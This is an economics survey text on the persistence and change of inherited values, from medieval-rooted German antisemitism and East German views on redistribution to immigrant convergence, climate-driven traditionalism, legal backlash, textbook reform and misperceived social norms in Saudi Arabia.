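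Migration makes the requirement stricter. Voigtländer and Voth assume that newcomers made up 2% of residents per generation before 1820 and 10% afterward. At those rates, just over half of a town's residents in 1920 had ancestors there in 1350. If newcomers brought average attitudes and never adopted local ones, migration alone would have cut the gap almost in half. For 30% of the gap to survive, the families who stayed would have had to pass on about 97% of the difference each generation.

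No known family influence is that reliable, but a town's average attitude can barely change even when individual families change a lot from one generation to the next. A child whose parents don't hate Jews may still learn to hate them from neighbours, a priest or a teacher. The newcomers' children may have learned the local attitude in the same way, in which case migration diluted it less.

Local reminders may also have renewed the hatred in each generation. If only 80% of the gap survives each generation but reminders add back 0.06 standard deviations each time, the gap settles at 0.06 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 0.3 standard deviations. Small, regular reminders can therefore sustain a gap even when inheritance is far from perfect.

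The Bavarian town of Deggendorf celebrated its 1337 attack on the Jews every year until 1968. Some churches and houses displayed carvings of Jews in obscene contact with a pig, and passion plays often portrayed Jews as the killers of Christ. Such reminders could explain lasting differences between neighbouring towns only if the reminders also differed from town to town. Printed images and Martin Luther's antisemitic tracts circulated too widely to do so. The carvings are a better explanation because all of those in the sample were in towns that had attacked their Jews, but only 5.5% of those towns had one. Anti-Jewish riots in 1819 were also more common in these towns, but only 6% of them had one. Unless festivals or sermons were much more common than the surviving evidence shows, renewal explains only part of the persistence.

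### Children who grew up under the Nazis

The Nazi government set out to change the values of a generation within a few years. It rewrote the school curriculum around race and made young people join the Hitler Youth, whose official handbook devoted 45 of its 105 pages to racial ideology. Films, books and radio carried the same message.

Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, looked for traces of that indoctrination more than 50 years later. They used national surveys from 1996 and 2006 that asked seven questions about Jews, each answered on a seven-point scale. Their sample included about 5,300 people from 264 towns and cities and left out anyone with a foreign parent or grandparent. They called respondents who answered 6 or 7 to three of the questions "committed" antisemites. Those questions were whether Jews have too much influence in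 the world, are partly to blame for their own persecution, and exploit their status as victims.

About 4% of all respondents met this standard. Among those born in the 1930s, about 10% did, more than double the share among people born in the decade before or after. Their average answer to the seven questions was also 0.35 points more hostile, after allowing for education, sex and other characteristics. Old age can't explain this, because people born before the 1920s were older but less antisemitic.

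People born in the 1920s had more years of Nazi schooling and, as one might expect, unusually hostile views toward Jews on average. The women among them included more committed antisemites than usual, but the men did not. Voigtländer and Voth suggest that the most fanatical young men volunteered for the Waffen-SS, the military arm of the SS, and died in disproportionate numbers. In support, they found that places with more antisemitic activity before the war had fewer men of this age who survived to take part in the surveys.

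Research on formative years would not necessarily have predicted so strong an effect on children. Charnysh calls the years from 18 to 25 impressionable, when people are more likely to change their values and look beyond their parents for role models. Germans born in the 1930s were no older than 15 when the Nazis fell. They spent their impressionable years under governments that had rejected Nazism, yet many kept what they had learned as children. One possible reason is that prejudice starts early. Voigtländer and Voth cite studies from several countries in which preschool children already favoured their own group and disliked others.

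The beliefs children had absorbed at home or from neighbours also mattered. Openly antisemitic parties ran in German elections between 1890 and 1912, and their results show where hostility to Jews was common before the Nazis. In places where these parties had won no votes, people born in the 1930s were still about 4 percentage points more likely than others to be committed antisemites. Where the parties had won 10%, the difference was about 8 points. Voigtländer and Voth attribute the greater effect of the Nazis' message in places with earlier antisemitic support to confirmation bias, the tendency to accept information more readily when it fits existing beliefs.

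They also tested whether the local strength of propaganda mattered. The number of radio subscribers, cinema seats and Nazi Party members per person did not predict which towns' children became more antisemitic. They conclude, by elimination, that schools and youth organisations probably had the greatest effect. They could not test this directly because these institutions reached children everywhere, which left no comparison group. The children also lived through the war and its aftermath, which may have affected their views too.

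Nationally, the effect of the indoctrination did not last much beyond the people who had received it. The share of committed antisemites among Germans born after 1950 was only about a third as high as among those born in the 1930s. But local differences persisted. In the third of places where antisemitic parties had been strongest before 1914, nearly 8% of respondents were committed antisemites, compared with just over 2% in the third where they had been weakest. Even after allowing for these election results, towns with unusually many extremists born in the 1930s also had more antisemitism among people born after 1945, including those born after 1975. Children may have learned from the indoctrinated generation, although some unmeasured feature of these towns could have influenced both groups.

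### East and West Germans after 1990

For about four decades, East Germans lived in a state that ran most of the economy and redistributed income extensively. In *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs Schuendeln (2005) found that after reunification, East Germans favoured redistribution and state intervention more than West Germans did, even after allowing for their different economic interests. The difference was largest among older people, who had lived under communism longest. It was also shrinking, and Alesina and Fuchs Schuendeln calculated that it would disappear within one to two generations, or about 20 to 40 years.

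In 1997 and 2002, participants in the German Socio-Economic Panel, which surveys the same households repeatedly, said whether the state or private organisations should be responsible for the financial security of families, the unemployed, the sick, the old and people who need care. In 1997, East Germans were 15 to 18 percentage points more likely than comparable West Germans to say this was only or mostly the state's job. By 2002, the gaps had narrowed by 4 to 6.5 points.

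The panel survey included the question again in 2017, so the forecast can be checked. If the gaps were closing within 20 to 40 years of 2002, each should have shrunk by between 38% and 75% by 2017. The gap in support for the unemployed shrank about as forecast, and at its recent pace the rest would have closed by about 2025. The gap in support for the sick shrank only from 11.3 to 9.8 points, or 13%, and at that pace would take another 98 years to close. The gap would take 144 years to close for support in old age and 208 for support for people who need care.

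These long forecasts are no more trustworthy than the original one, since they also extend a straight line from two surveys. Assuming a constant retention rate works no better. If the gap on support for the sick had kept shrinking by the same proportion as it did between 1997 and 2002, it would have been between 3 and 5 points in 2017, but it was nearly 10. The gap shrank quickly at first and then almost stopped shrinking, which is the same kind of curve that Stuhler's model with two inherited endowments produces. Something similar may have happened here if East Germans quickly gave up some opinions but held others more deeply.

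Among the 2,327 panel members who answered in all three years, the gap between East and West did not narrow significantly after 2002 on any of the five questions. On support for the unemployed, it narrowed by 6.8 points in the whole sample but by only half a point among these people. Most of the later convergence therefore came from younger Germans replacing older ones, not from people changing their minds. West Germans also moved toward the eastern view, becoming more favourable to state support on all five questions between 1997 and 2017.

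This slow change is surprising because, as Giuliano concludes, attitudes to redistribution usually adapt faster than norms with deep historical roots. Part of the explanation may be that unemployment remained higher in the east, since people in regions with high unemployment want more from the state. Controlling for regional unemployment reduces the estimated gap in 1997 by roughly a quarter to a third.

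Parents seem to have passed on some of the difference. In 2017 the panel included nearly 900 people born in the 1990s, who had never lived in a divided Germany. Those with at least one parent from the former East Germany were more likely to want the state to support families, and probably more likely to want it to support the old. On the other three questions the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Being born in the east made no detectable difference once researchers accounted for where the parents came from. This is only weak evidence of vertical transmission, because most people with eastern parents were also born in the east and the sample was too small to separate the two influences precisely.

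It is less clear what communism taught people. *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences*, a summary by the American research organisation NBER of a paper it issued, gives two possibilities. East Germans may have believed what they learned about communism at school, or they may have grown used to a large state. A survey from 2018 offers some evidence for habit. Researchers used East Germans' answers about their lives before 1990 to identify those who had joined the protests against the regime in 1989 and 1990. In 1997 even these opponents had been significantly more favourable to state support than West Germans on four of the five questions. People can evidently reject a government and still expect the next one to provide what it did. However, the survey relied on memories almost 30 years old, and some protesters may have wanted a better form of socialism rather than an end to it.

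### Differences from before the division

All of this assumes that East and West Germans were alike until the country was divided. Becker, Mergele and Woessmann challenged that assumption in 2020. They documented differences between the two regions that predated the division, and argued that the people who left East Germany between 1949 and 1961, when the Berlin Wall closed the last easy way out, were not typical of the population. If people who disliked a large state were more likely to leave, those who remained would have favoured one more strongly even if communism had changed nobody's mind.

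The simple gap between East and West therefore can't measure the effect of communism. Defenders of the original study reply that the gap is larger among people who spent longer under the two systems, as one would expect if the systems had shaped them. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because an old regional difference that was already fading would also be largest among the oldest people. The effect of emigration would be largest among them too, since most adults who left before 1961 belonged to the oldest generation in the surveys. People born between 1946 and 1960 also show a larger gap than those born later. They were too young to decide for themselves whether to leave, but their parents decided for them, so emigration could have affected this group too.

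East Germans who were surveyed in 1997 and again in 2002 had moved closer to West German opinion on several questions. Prewar differences and emigration before 1961 would not make individuals change their minds decades later, but life under a new system could. This shows that political systems can influence such opinions in adulthood, though it does not show how much of the original gap communism created. Some of the gap may have arisen after 1990, because the survey did not include these questions until seven years after reunification, when many East Germans had already lived through mass unemployment and rapid privatisation.

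The objection also does not affect the evidence for a slowdown after 2002, which depends only on how opinions changed between surveys. If part of the gap predates the division, it has already lasted through two changes of political system, so its slow disappearance would be less surprising.

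## Which values immigrants' descendants keep, and when tradition pays

Immigrants change their surroundings by moving, whereas East Germans stayed in place while their political system changed. Economists study immigrants' children because immigrants bring their families' values with them. Some families arrived generations before others, so researchers can also see how much of an inherited difference remains after a century.

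Most studies of this kind stop at immigrants' children. Giavazzi, Petkov and Schiantarelli (2019), in *Culture*, followed 24 attitudes through four generations in the United States and found that stopping at the children can lead to the wrong conclusion.

### Four generations in the United States

Their data come from the General Social Survey, which has asked American adults about trust, religion, family, sex, politics and much else since the 1970s. They used about 21 rounds, up to 2014. Seven ancestry groups had enough respondents to study: British, Irish, German, Italian, Polish, Scandinavian and Mexican.

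Comparing recent immigrants with the great-grandchildren of earlier ones would be misleading, because Ireland, for example, had different values in the 1890s than it did after 1945. Giavazzi and colleagues therefore assembled a "synthetic dynasty" of people who needn't be related. Immigrants born around 1900 represent the first generation, immigrants' children born between 1917 and 1941 the second, and so on to a fourth generation born from 1967 onwards. The survey reached so few of the oldest immigrants that the researchers pooled them with immigrants born up to 1941.

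For each attitude, they estimated how far each generation of each group was from the American norm, allowing for age, income, education, religion and other characteristics. They defined the norm as the average attitude of Americans of European descent whose families had been in the country for at least four generations. By their preferred test, a group had converged if its original gap had shrunk by at least half.

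| Attitudes | Converged by the second generation | Converged by the fourth generation |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation (whether others are trustworthy, fair and helpful) | 33% | 81% |
| Family and children | 43% | 67% |
| Gender roles | 43% | 64% |
| Abortion | about 57% | 57% |
| Whether effort or luck brings success | about 57% | 57% |
| Politics and the role of government | about 43% | 43% |
| Sexual behaviour | about 43% | 43% |

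Of the attitudes in the table, those to cooperation had converged least by the second generation but most by the fourth. On trust alone, one group in seven had converged by the second generation and five in seven by the fourth. The percentages are coarse, because with seven groups the result for a single question can only change in steps of about 14 points. But the increases in convergence for cooperation and family were larger than chance would easily produce, unlike the increase for gender roles.

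Giavazzi and colleagues describe attitudes to cooperation as slow to move at first, but the figures are consistent with a constant rate of change. Halving a gap in one generation requires a retention rate of 0.5 or less, whereas a rate of 0.79 is enough to halve it over the three steps from the first generation to the fourth. If 70% of a gap survived each generation, 70% would remain in the second and 34% in the fourth, so the gap would not have halved by the second generation but would have by the fourth, despite shrinking at a constant rate.

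Views on government are harder to fit to a constant rate of change. Some groups had moved a long way by the second generation, but the share that had converged hardly changed over the next two generations. East German opinion after 1990 also moved quickly at first and changed little afterwards.

The speed of convergence also varied widely within the categories. Opinions on divorce law converged fastest of all. Views on whether a mother's job harms her children converged quickly, but views on whether women are suited to politics did not. Fourth-generation Italian Americans were still more conservative than the norm about women in politics, though not about women at work. Attitudes to abortion on request changed less than attitudes to abortion after rape or for medical reasons. Most religious attitudes converged fairly slowly.

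The method could make values look either more or less persistent than they are. Respondents with mixed ancestry named the country they felt closest to, and only half the sample named just one. Someone who still feels Italian after four generations may have kept more Italian values than a cousin who doesn't, which would overstate persistence. But the fourth generation of each European group is itself part of the norm, so some convergence is built in. Small samples of first-generation immigrants may also have exaggerated some of the original gaps, which would then seem to shrink. These problems affect every attitude, so they cast more doubt on the overall amount of convergence than on which attitudes converged most. The ranking also stayed much the same when the researchers required gaps to shrink by a third or two thirds instead of half.

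### Inherited trust

Yann Algan and Pierre Cahuc seemed to reach a different conclusion about trust in 2010. Giavazzi and colleagues report that Algan and Cahuc found more trust among Americans whose ancestors came from countries where people were more trusting, even in the fourth generation. Giuliano adds that this link weakens gradually with each generation.

Both findings can be true, because a gap can shrink a lot without disappearing. Suppose 50% of established Americans trust strangers, and immigrants arrive from three countries where 20%, 40% and 70% do. If 30% of each gap remains by the fourth generation, then 41%, 47% and 56% of the immigrants' descendants will trust strangers. All three groups would pass the convergence test, yet their order would still match the order of their ancestral countries. In the actual survey, Americans of Mexican and Italian descent were still well below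 the norm on trust in the fourth generation.

The result is also consistent with the trust trap, in which mistrustful people avoid strangers and so never learn that most are honest. Immigrants' descendants can't easily avoid strangers, because they work and study among them, so they see evidence of honesty that people in a uniformly mistrustful society miss.

### Conflicting accounts of redistribution

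Giuliano's review describes views on redistribution in two ways that are hard to reconcile. When discussing the four-generation study, it places politics and the role of government among the attitudes that converge least. In its conclusion, it lists redistribution, along with the importance of effort for success, among those that adapt within one or two generations.

The 2019 study supports the first description. The three questions in its government category are whether the government should reduce income differences, whether it should help the poor, and where respondents place themselves politically. On the last two questions, no more than three of the seven groups had converged by the fourth generation. Giavazzi and colleagues also describe opinions on income differences and beliefs about effort and luck as rather slow to change.

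The other description probably comes from an earlier version of the study. In its abstract, Giavazzi, Schiantarelli and Petkov wrote that political orientation and deep religious values changed very slowly, while other values, including attitudes toward cooperation, redistribution, effort and premarital sex, changed faster. In the 2019 version, only cooperation, of those four, was still among the fastest. The earlier version covered only European immigrants and the later one included Mexicans, though that may not be the only reason the results differ. The finding that trust converges quickly is therefore more reliable than the exact rank of redistribution. Still, the better evidence is that views on redistribution change slowly, which makes the slowdown in East Germany after 2002 less surprising than it first seemed.

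### What a child gains by fitting in

To explain why some values give way sooner, Giavazzi and colleagues model a child who decides whether to keep a family value or adopt the majority's. Two people who share the value get a benefit V from dealing with each other. A child who keeps the family's value loses a fraction a of that benefit when dealing with the majority. A child who switches loses a smaller fraction b when dealing with the family's own group. If that group makes up a share q of the people the child meets, the gain from switching is

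(1 − q)aV − qbV.

The child switches if this gain is greater than the loss from abandoning the family's value. That loss varies from child to child and rises with the effort the parents have put into teaching the value.

Suppose V is 10, a is 0.5 and b is 0.2. A child who meets members of the family's group 10% of the time gains 4.5 − 0.2 = 4.3 by switching. In a segregated neighbourhood where the figure is 40%, the gain is only 3 − 0.8 = 2.2. If each child also loses 3 by switching, only the first will switch. A group can therefore keep its values by living together, even if it is a tiny minority nationally. In the model of Bisin and Verdier, differences last because parents put more effort into teaching their values when their group is small. In this model, differences can last without that extra effort, because children don't gain by switching once their own group makes up a large enough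 share of the people they meet.

Trust affects nearly every dealing with a stranger, so a mistrustful child has a lot to gain from becoming more trusting. Opinions on abortion or taxes rarely get in the way of buying a car or doing a job, and parents may care more about passing them on. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers relied on their own judgment of which attitudes bring larger gains and did not measure them. Belief in life after death also converged quickly, though it has no obvious commercial use.

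Attitudes to working mothers can also change because people see what happens to others. Giuliano describes models in which women are unsure whether working will harm their children and learn from women who already work. When few women work, there is little evidence to learn from and attitudes barely change, but each woman who takes a job adds to it. Olivetti and co-authors found signs of this among American teenagers. Girls were more likely to work years later if more of their schoolmates' mothers had worked, whether or not their own mothers had. An increase of one standard deviation in the share of working mothers raised the girls' later participation in the workforce by 8% of its average.

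The model also predicts differences between groups. Groups from countries with stronger family ties had converged on fewer attitudes (a rank correlation of −0.62), as had groups who lived in more segregated neighbourhoods (−0.56). Groups whose first generation knew more English had converged on more (0.43). All three correlations are in the predicted direction, but with only seven groups, each could be due to chance. Poland was the only country of origin for which most attitudes had not converged.

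### When copying the last generation pays

Some groups drop their traditions almost at once. In *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change*, Giuliano and Nunn (2021) mention the Puritans who settled Providence Island, off Nicaragua, in the early seventeenth century and soon turned to large-scale slavery and privateering. To explain why some societies keep their customs more than others, Giuliano and Nunn tested a hypothesis from evolutionary anthropology that tradition is more useful where conditions change less from one generation to the next.

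Inherited rules can contain knowledge that nobody can explain. In many parts of Latin America, people traditionally boil maize with limestone or ash before grinding it. This lets the body absorb more niacin and so prevents pellagra, a deficiency disease, but people did it long before anyone knew this. Someone who dropped the step because it seemed pointless would have fallen ill.

In the model, each person chooses once between two actions. The right action for current conditions gains them β and the wrong one loses them β. Learners give up κ, which is smaller than β, to find out which action is right, so they end up with β − κ. Copiers give up nothing and imitate a random member of the previous generation. In each generation there is a probability Δ of a shock, after which each action is equally likely to be right, so half of all shocks leave the old action right.

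Let x be the share of copiers. A copier's action is certain to be right if it goes back to a learner and no shock has happened since. The copier may have imitated a learner directly, which has a probability of (1 − x)(1 − Δ) if we include the chance that no shock intervened. Or the copier may have imitated a copier who imitated a learner, with a probability of x(1 − x)(1 − Δ)², and so on. Adding up all these chains gives

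S = (1 − x)(1 − Δ) / (1 − x(1 − Δ)).

If a shock has occurred in the meantime, the copied action is as likely to be wrong as right and gains nothing on average. A copier's expected payoff is therefore βS, which falls as x rises because copiers more often imitate other copiers whose information may be out of date.

More successful types have more children in the model, so the population settles where copying and learning pay equally well. Setting βS equal to β − κ and solving for x gives

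x = (κ − Δβ) / (κ(1 − Δ)).

If Δ is above κ/β, shocks are so frequent that nobody copies.

The share of copiers, x, is also the per-generation retention rate of the old action after a change. Suppose everyone follows the old action when conditions change once and then stay the same. Learners switch immediately. Copiers keep the old action only if the person they imitate had it, so a share x of the population still has it after one generation, x² after two, and so on. The table shows the results when learning takes away 40% of the benefit of the right action (κ = 0.4β). The last column is for a variant with many possible actions, in which every shock makes a new action right and all earlier ones wrong.

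| Chance of a shock per generation | Share who copy | Half-life of an outdated action, in generations | Share who copy if every shock makes all earlier actions wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92% | 8.4 | 79% |
| 10% | 83% | 3.8 | 56% |
| 20% | 63% | 1.5 | 0% |
| 40% | 0% | under 1 | 0% |

A society that sees a shock every 20 generations on average will thus take more than eight generations to get halfway to a better practice, even though each copier is behaving sensibly. Wherever the table shows both copiers and learners, copiers are right 80% of the time, just often enough to do as well as learners once the learners' effort is counted. Everyone ends up with β − κ, the same as if nobody copied, because in this model the effort that copying saves is offset by having fewer people finding things out.

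The model may also help explain why views on government fade slowly, although Giuliano and Nunn did not design it for this. If learning the right action takes more effort than the action is worth, everyone follows tradition. Working out the best tax policy takes a lot of effort, and one voter gains almost nothing personally from getting it right. People can lose a lot by misjudging whether strangers are honest, so they have more reason to find that out for themselves.

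### Climate records and tradition today

To test the model, Giuliano and Nunn used climate to measure how much conditions had changed for people's ancestors. Climate affected daily life, and people could not significantly alter it before 1900. Ice cores, tree rings, corals and other natural records give estimates of temperature around the world since the year 500. For each place, Giuliano and Nunn calculated the average temperature in each of the seventy 20-year generations up to 1900, then how much those averages varied. They then used maps of ethnic homelands and languages to work out how unstable the climate had been for the ancestors of people alive today.

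The first test used the World Values Survey, in which people rated how much they resembled someone who thinks tradition is important. Across 74 countries, one standard deviation more instability went with a score 0.20 points lower on a six-point scale, a sizeable difference equal to 36% of the standard deviation between countries. But countries differ in many other ways, so comparing ethnic groups within the same country is more informative. In that comparison, the difference was only 0.08 points, or about 5% of the standard deviation between individuals.

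They also found that old customs predicted present ones better where the ancestral climate had been stable. In the country with the most stable ancestral climate, a share of women in the labour force that was 10 percentage points higher in 1970 predicted a share 6.6 points higher in 2012, while in the country with the least stable climate it predicted no difference. Polygamy and cousin marriage also persisted less where the climate had been unstable.

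In a third test, Giuliano and Nunn compared immigrants' children living in the same American city, so the local climate and economy could not explain the results.

- Among married women with a mother born abroad, 32% had a husband from the same background. One standard deviation more instability in the mother's country lowered this by 4.4 percentage points. The effect was weaker for men.
- About 12% of American-born people with ancestors from non-English-speaking countries mainly spoke another language at home. One standard deviation more instability lowered the figure by 3.1 points.
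- Instability also weakened the link between parent and child. A mother who spoke the ancestral language at home raised the chance that her child did too by about 53 points if the ancestral climate was one standard deviation more stable than average, and by about 41 points if it was one standard deviation less stable.

The education of fathers and sons followed the same pattern. When immigrant fathers from one country had one point more schooling than those from another, on a ten-level scale, their sons had 0.58 points more if the climate had been relatively stable and 0.33 points more if it had been relatively unstable. These figures are roughly the share of a group difference in education that lasts from one generation to the next. If the same shares applied to every generation, 11% of a difference would remain after four generations with the more stable climate and about 1% with the less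 stable one.

The last test concerned Indigenous peoples in the United States and Canada. They had not chosen to emigrate, so the test avoids the problem that migrants are an unusual sample. About 18% of the Native Americans in the US data spoke an Indigenous language at home. One standard deviation more climatic instability in their people's homeland lowered that share by 12 percentage points, by far the largest effect relative to the average. Climate is probably not the whole reason, because governments and settlers treated Indigenous peoples very differently from one region to another, and comparing people who live in the same city today does not remove those differences.

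### How far to trust the climate results

Four tests on different populations agree, but they all depend on the same kind of map of past climate instability. Climates were generally less stable far from the equator and far from large bodies of water, and countries with less stable climates tend to be richer. The results held when Giuliano and Nunn controlled for income and distance from the equator, and in further checks for nearness to water, education and general trust. Instability also did not predict a range of other cultural traits, as we would expect if it mattered specifically for tradition.

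Kelly's objection that neighbouring places resemble one another still applies. The global climate data come in squares about 555 kilometres wide, so many neighbouring groups have the same score. The 83 Indigenous peoples in the American test occupied only 40 squares. Giuliano and Nunn allowed for similarity within a square, but adjacent squares can be alike too.

More detailed records of drought in North America, based on 1,845 sets of tree rings, partly answer this objection. The records use squares about 55 kilometres wide, and the 82 peoples studied fall into 80 of them. Peoples whose ancestors lived in less stable climates were again less likely to have kept their languages.

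The drought records are also accurate enough to separate changes between generations from ordinary good and bad years. Large swings from year to year went with more use of the ancestral language, whereas a general link between harsh or variable climates and weak traditions would predict less. Giuliano and Nunn suggest that erratic weather makes it harder to work out what is best, which makes copying more attractive. However, the two kinds of variability tend to occur in the same places, with a correlation of 0.69, so the data can't separate their effects very cleanly.

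Antisemitism persisted less in the German towns with more trade and growth, where conditions changed more. Giuliano and Nunn see this as further support for the model, but migration may explain the pattern instead. Comparing immigrants' children within one city provides better evidence, because it follows people by ancestry and holds their present surroundings fixed.

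## Attempts to change inherited norms by law, schooling, money and information

Most immigrant families changed their values gradually, without being ordered to. After the First World War, several American states tried to speed up this change among German-American families by keeping German out of schools. In at least two of those states, the children grew up more attached to their German background.

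### Banning German in American schools

In 1900, German immigrants and their children made up more than a tenth of the US population. Many of the children went to church schools that taught partly in German, and Cincinnati and Indianapolis had bilingual public schools. Other Americans mostly thought of Germans as well assimilated until the United States entered World War I in 1917, when mobs began attacking them. Between 1917 and 1923, 23 states restricted foreign languages in elementary schools. In 1919, Ohio and Indiana banned German by name in public, private and church schools. The Supreme Court ended the bans in private schools in 1923.

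Fouka (2016), in *Backlash*, studied the sons of German-born parents who lived near the borders between Ohio and Indiana, which banned German in schools, and Michigan and Kentucky, which did not. Men born before 1903 were too old for the ban to affect their schooling. Fouka measured how much younger men differed from older ones in the two states with a ban, then subtracted the same difference in the two states without one. This removes any fixed differences between the states and any trend they all shared.

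The younger men in Ohio and Indiana gave their children more distinctively German names, by about the difference between Ted and Adelbert. They were 7 to 9 percentage points more likely to marry within their ethnic group. In a separate sample from army records, they were about 7 points less likely to volunteer for the Second World War, a large drop given that 13% of men their age volunteered. The bans on church schools lasted four years, and their effects were still visible two decades later.

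The marriage result is the weakest of the three. Before Fouka adjusted for the number of potential German spouses nearby, the estimate was in the opposite direction. Fouka also reassigned the law at random to different states and birth years 10,000 times to see how often chance would produce effects this large. Chance did so less often for names and volunteering than for marriage. All three results depend on only four states.

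Wartime hostility is an unlikely explanation. It peaked when the older men were of an age to marry, so it should have affected them at least as much. Michigan also had a strong campaign against German, which historians say failed largely by chance. The ban did not affect volunteering among Italian-Americans, who had no comparable network of schools. It also did not make German-American children leave school earlier, and if anything they stayed slightly longer.

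Fouka studied only behavior and inferred a stronger German identity from it. That inference is reasonable because choices about names, marriage and military service have serious enough consequences to suggest identity, though a man might also have avoided fighting Germany because he resented how America had treated his family.

### How a ban can strengthen what it targets

Fouka's explanation is that parents and churches put more effort into teaching German culture once schools stopped. In later slides, Fouka (2023) offered data on Sunday schools and German-language church services as direct evidence of this. The effect on names was stronger where Germans were a smaller share of the population, as Bisin and Verdier's model predicts, and where more people belonged to the Lutheran church, which was the most committed to teaching in German. Men with only one German parent did not choose more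 German names, although they were about as reluctant to volunteer as the others.

Extra teaching at home could cancel the effect of a ban, but it takes something more to reverse it. In Fouka's model, the missing element is other people, because a strong German identity is more rewarding among friends who share it. Suppose each family by itself would replace 60% of the German influence that the school used to provide. The ban would still work, though less well than the government hoped. Now suppose each family also adds half of whatever extra effort its neighbours make on average. If x is the average extra effort, as a share of the influence lost at school, then

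x = 0.6 + 0.5x, so x = 1.2.

If families replace 120% of what the school took away, the children end up more German than they would without the ban. If families matched only 30% of their neighbours' extra effort, they would replace about 86%, and the ban would succeed. A modest difference in how close-knit a community is can therefore determine whether the same law works or backfires.

Results elsewhere vary this much too. SIOE, a society of economists who study institutions, summarises research that found English-only school laws had very little effect on immigrant children in general, including on whether they served in the Second World War. Fouka's slides list nineteenth-century France among the places where school language policy did make the population more uniform.

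### Equal rights amendments

A law can also provoke people whose lives it barely affects. Between 1970 and 1976, 15 American states added guarantees of equal rights for women to their constitutions. *Laws, Beliefs, and Backlash* (Wheaton, 2022) uses national surveys to compare opinion before and after the amendments, both in these states and in neighbouring states without one. Respondents said whether their views were closer to the idea that men and women are equal or that a woman's place is in the home.

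Before the amendments, about 56% of men favoured equality. Afterwards the share fell by about 15 percentage points, according to *Do Social Laws Always Cause a Backlash?*, UCLA Anderson Review's summary of the research. Women became more likely to believe in equality. Men's support later began rising again from the lower level, and Wheaton estimates that the amendments set it back by about a decade.

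Men's views changed significantly more in states that adopted an amendment than in states that held an equally vigorous campaign and voted it down, which suggests that the campaigns alone did not harden opinion. The evidence is weaker for amendments adopted before 1972, because the surveys first asked the question that year and there are no earlier answers to compare.

Wheaton's model resembles Fouka's. Parents care what their children believe, and the law also influences those beliefs, so parents who dislike the law try harder to teach their children the opposite. Consistent with the model, the backlash was strongest among men with children. It also appeared, more weakly, among young men of the next generation.

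Conservative laws had a similar effect. When states explicitly outlawed same-sex marriage in the 1990s and 2000s, approval of it rose there. After the Supreme Court legalised it nationwide in 2015, opinion turned against gay rights in the states that the ruling forced to change their laws. Wheaton found that opinion moved against the law in this way after every major US social law of the late twentieth century.

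These changes in stated values don't mean that the laws failed. White Americans' attitudes to Black people worsened after the Voting Rights Act of 1965, but the Act still let a great many Black Americans vote. The equal rights amendments had small direct effects, so the backlash may have outweighed them.

### New textbooks in China

The Chinese government had more success changing opinions when it rewrote its high-school politics textbooks. The new books emphasised the rule of law, the country's own form of "socialist democracy" and the limits of free markets. Provinces introduced them in different years between 2004 and 2010, and only for pupils starting high school, so pupils one year apart in the same province could study different books.

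In *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017), Cantoni, Chen and colleagues surveyed nearly 2,000 Peking University undergraduates from 29 provinces who had started high school between 2006 and 2009. They compared students from the same province who had used different textbooks, and accounted for general differences between year groups by including provinces that switched textbooks in other years. Nearly 95% of the students correctly identified the cover of the textbook they were supposed to have used.

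Students who had used the new books held views closer to those the government wanted. They trusted government officials more, thought bribery less common, and considered China more democratic, but were more doubtful about unrestrained democracy and free markets.

Other lessons failed. The government hoped to strengthen a national identity that included all ethnic groups, but students' views moved only slightly in that direction, and the change could have been due to chance. It also wanted students to care more about the environment, but their attitudes moved the other way, perhaps because they saw environmental protection as a threat to economic growth. These failures make it less likely that students were simply giving answers they had learned for exams, since they should then have repeated the environmental lessons too.

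The evidence on behavior is mixed. Students who had used the new books were less likely to invest in stocks and bonds, which fits their greater doubts about markets. They cooperated with ethnic minorities about as much as before and were not significantly more active in politics, though students in Beijing had few chances to be.

The reform therefore changed some values, at least for the few years between high school and the survey. But opinions about officials and markets may be easier to change than norms that families have taught for generations. National identity was probably the closest of these topics to an inherited norm, and it hardly changed. Fouka cites a study of Kenyan schoolgirls in which more education under a nationalist curriculum, if anything, strengthened tribal identities.

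### Pensions and living with parents

In some Indonesian ethnic groups, a daughter traditionally lives with her parents after marriage and supports them in old age, while in many Ghanaian groups a son does this. Bau (2021), in *Can Policy Change Culture?*, tested whether these customs weaken when a government pension gives parents another source of support.

As Bau explains in a VoxEU column, parents once had few ways to save for old age except by investing in their children, so it made sense to spend the most on the child who would stay. A World Bank blog post on the research reports that girls in the Indonesian groups had more schooling than their brothers, and boys in the Ghanaian groups had more than their sisters.

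For Indonesia, Bau compared women from groups with the custom to women from groups in which couples set up their own homes. Some had grown up where and when pension plans were widespread, and others had not. With widespread pensions, women from groups with the custom became less likely, relative to the other women, to live with their parents after marriage and to finish secondary school or university. If pensions affected everyone alike, for example because they arrived in richer places, the gap between the two kinds of group should have stayed the same. Bau found the same pattern among men in Ghana.

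The custom weakened within one generation without anyone having to argue against it. In an early draft, *Can Policy Crowd Out Culture?*, Bau (2016) described this as a change in what parents gain by passing a norm on. The results show that conduct changed, but not whether people stopped believing that a daughter or son ought to look after elderly parents or just stopped needing them to.

The loss of schooling was unintended. It happened because the custom had given parents a reason to educate one of their children. Removing the custom need not have this effect everywhere. Giuliano describes a study by Fetter and co-authors on the introduction of Social Security, the US public pension. Social Security also made adult children less likely to live near their parents, but these children earned more, probably because they could move to better jobs.

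### What married men in Riyadh thought other men believed

In Saudi Arabia, a husband commonly decides whether his wife may work. *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) found that most men there privately approved of women working outside the home but did not know that other men did too. Few women worked outside the home in 2017, which made it seem that most men disapproved.

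Researchers gathered 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in groups of about 30 from the same part of Riyadh. On average, each man already knew roughly half of his group. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but on average the men guessed that 63% of their group would agree. The researchers chose half of the men at random and showed them the true figure for their group. Every man could then either take a $5 gift card or sign his wife up for a service that matched women with jobs. Interviewers telephoned the men three to five months later, and 381 were included in the comparison.

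| Outcome | Men not told the true figure | Men told the true figure |
|---|---|---|
| Signed wife up for the job service | 23.5% | 32.0% |
| Wife had since applied for a job outside the home | 5.8% | 16.2% |
| Wife had since had an interview for one | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| Wife now worked outside the home | 7.4% | 9.4% |
| Would sign wife up for driving lessons | 65.3% | 76.4% |
| Average guess of how many neighbours approved | 43.9% | 56.6% |

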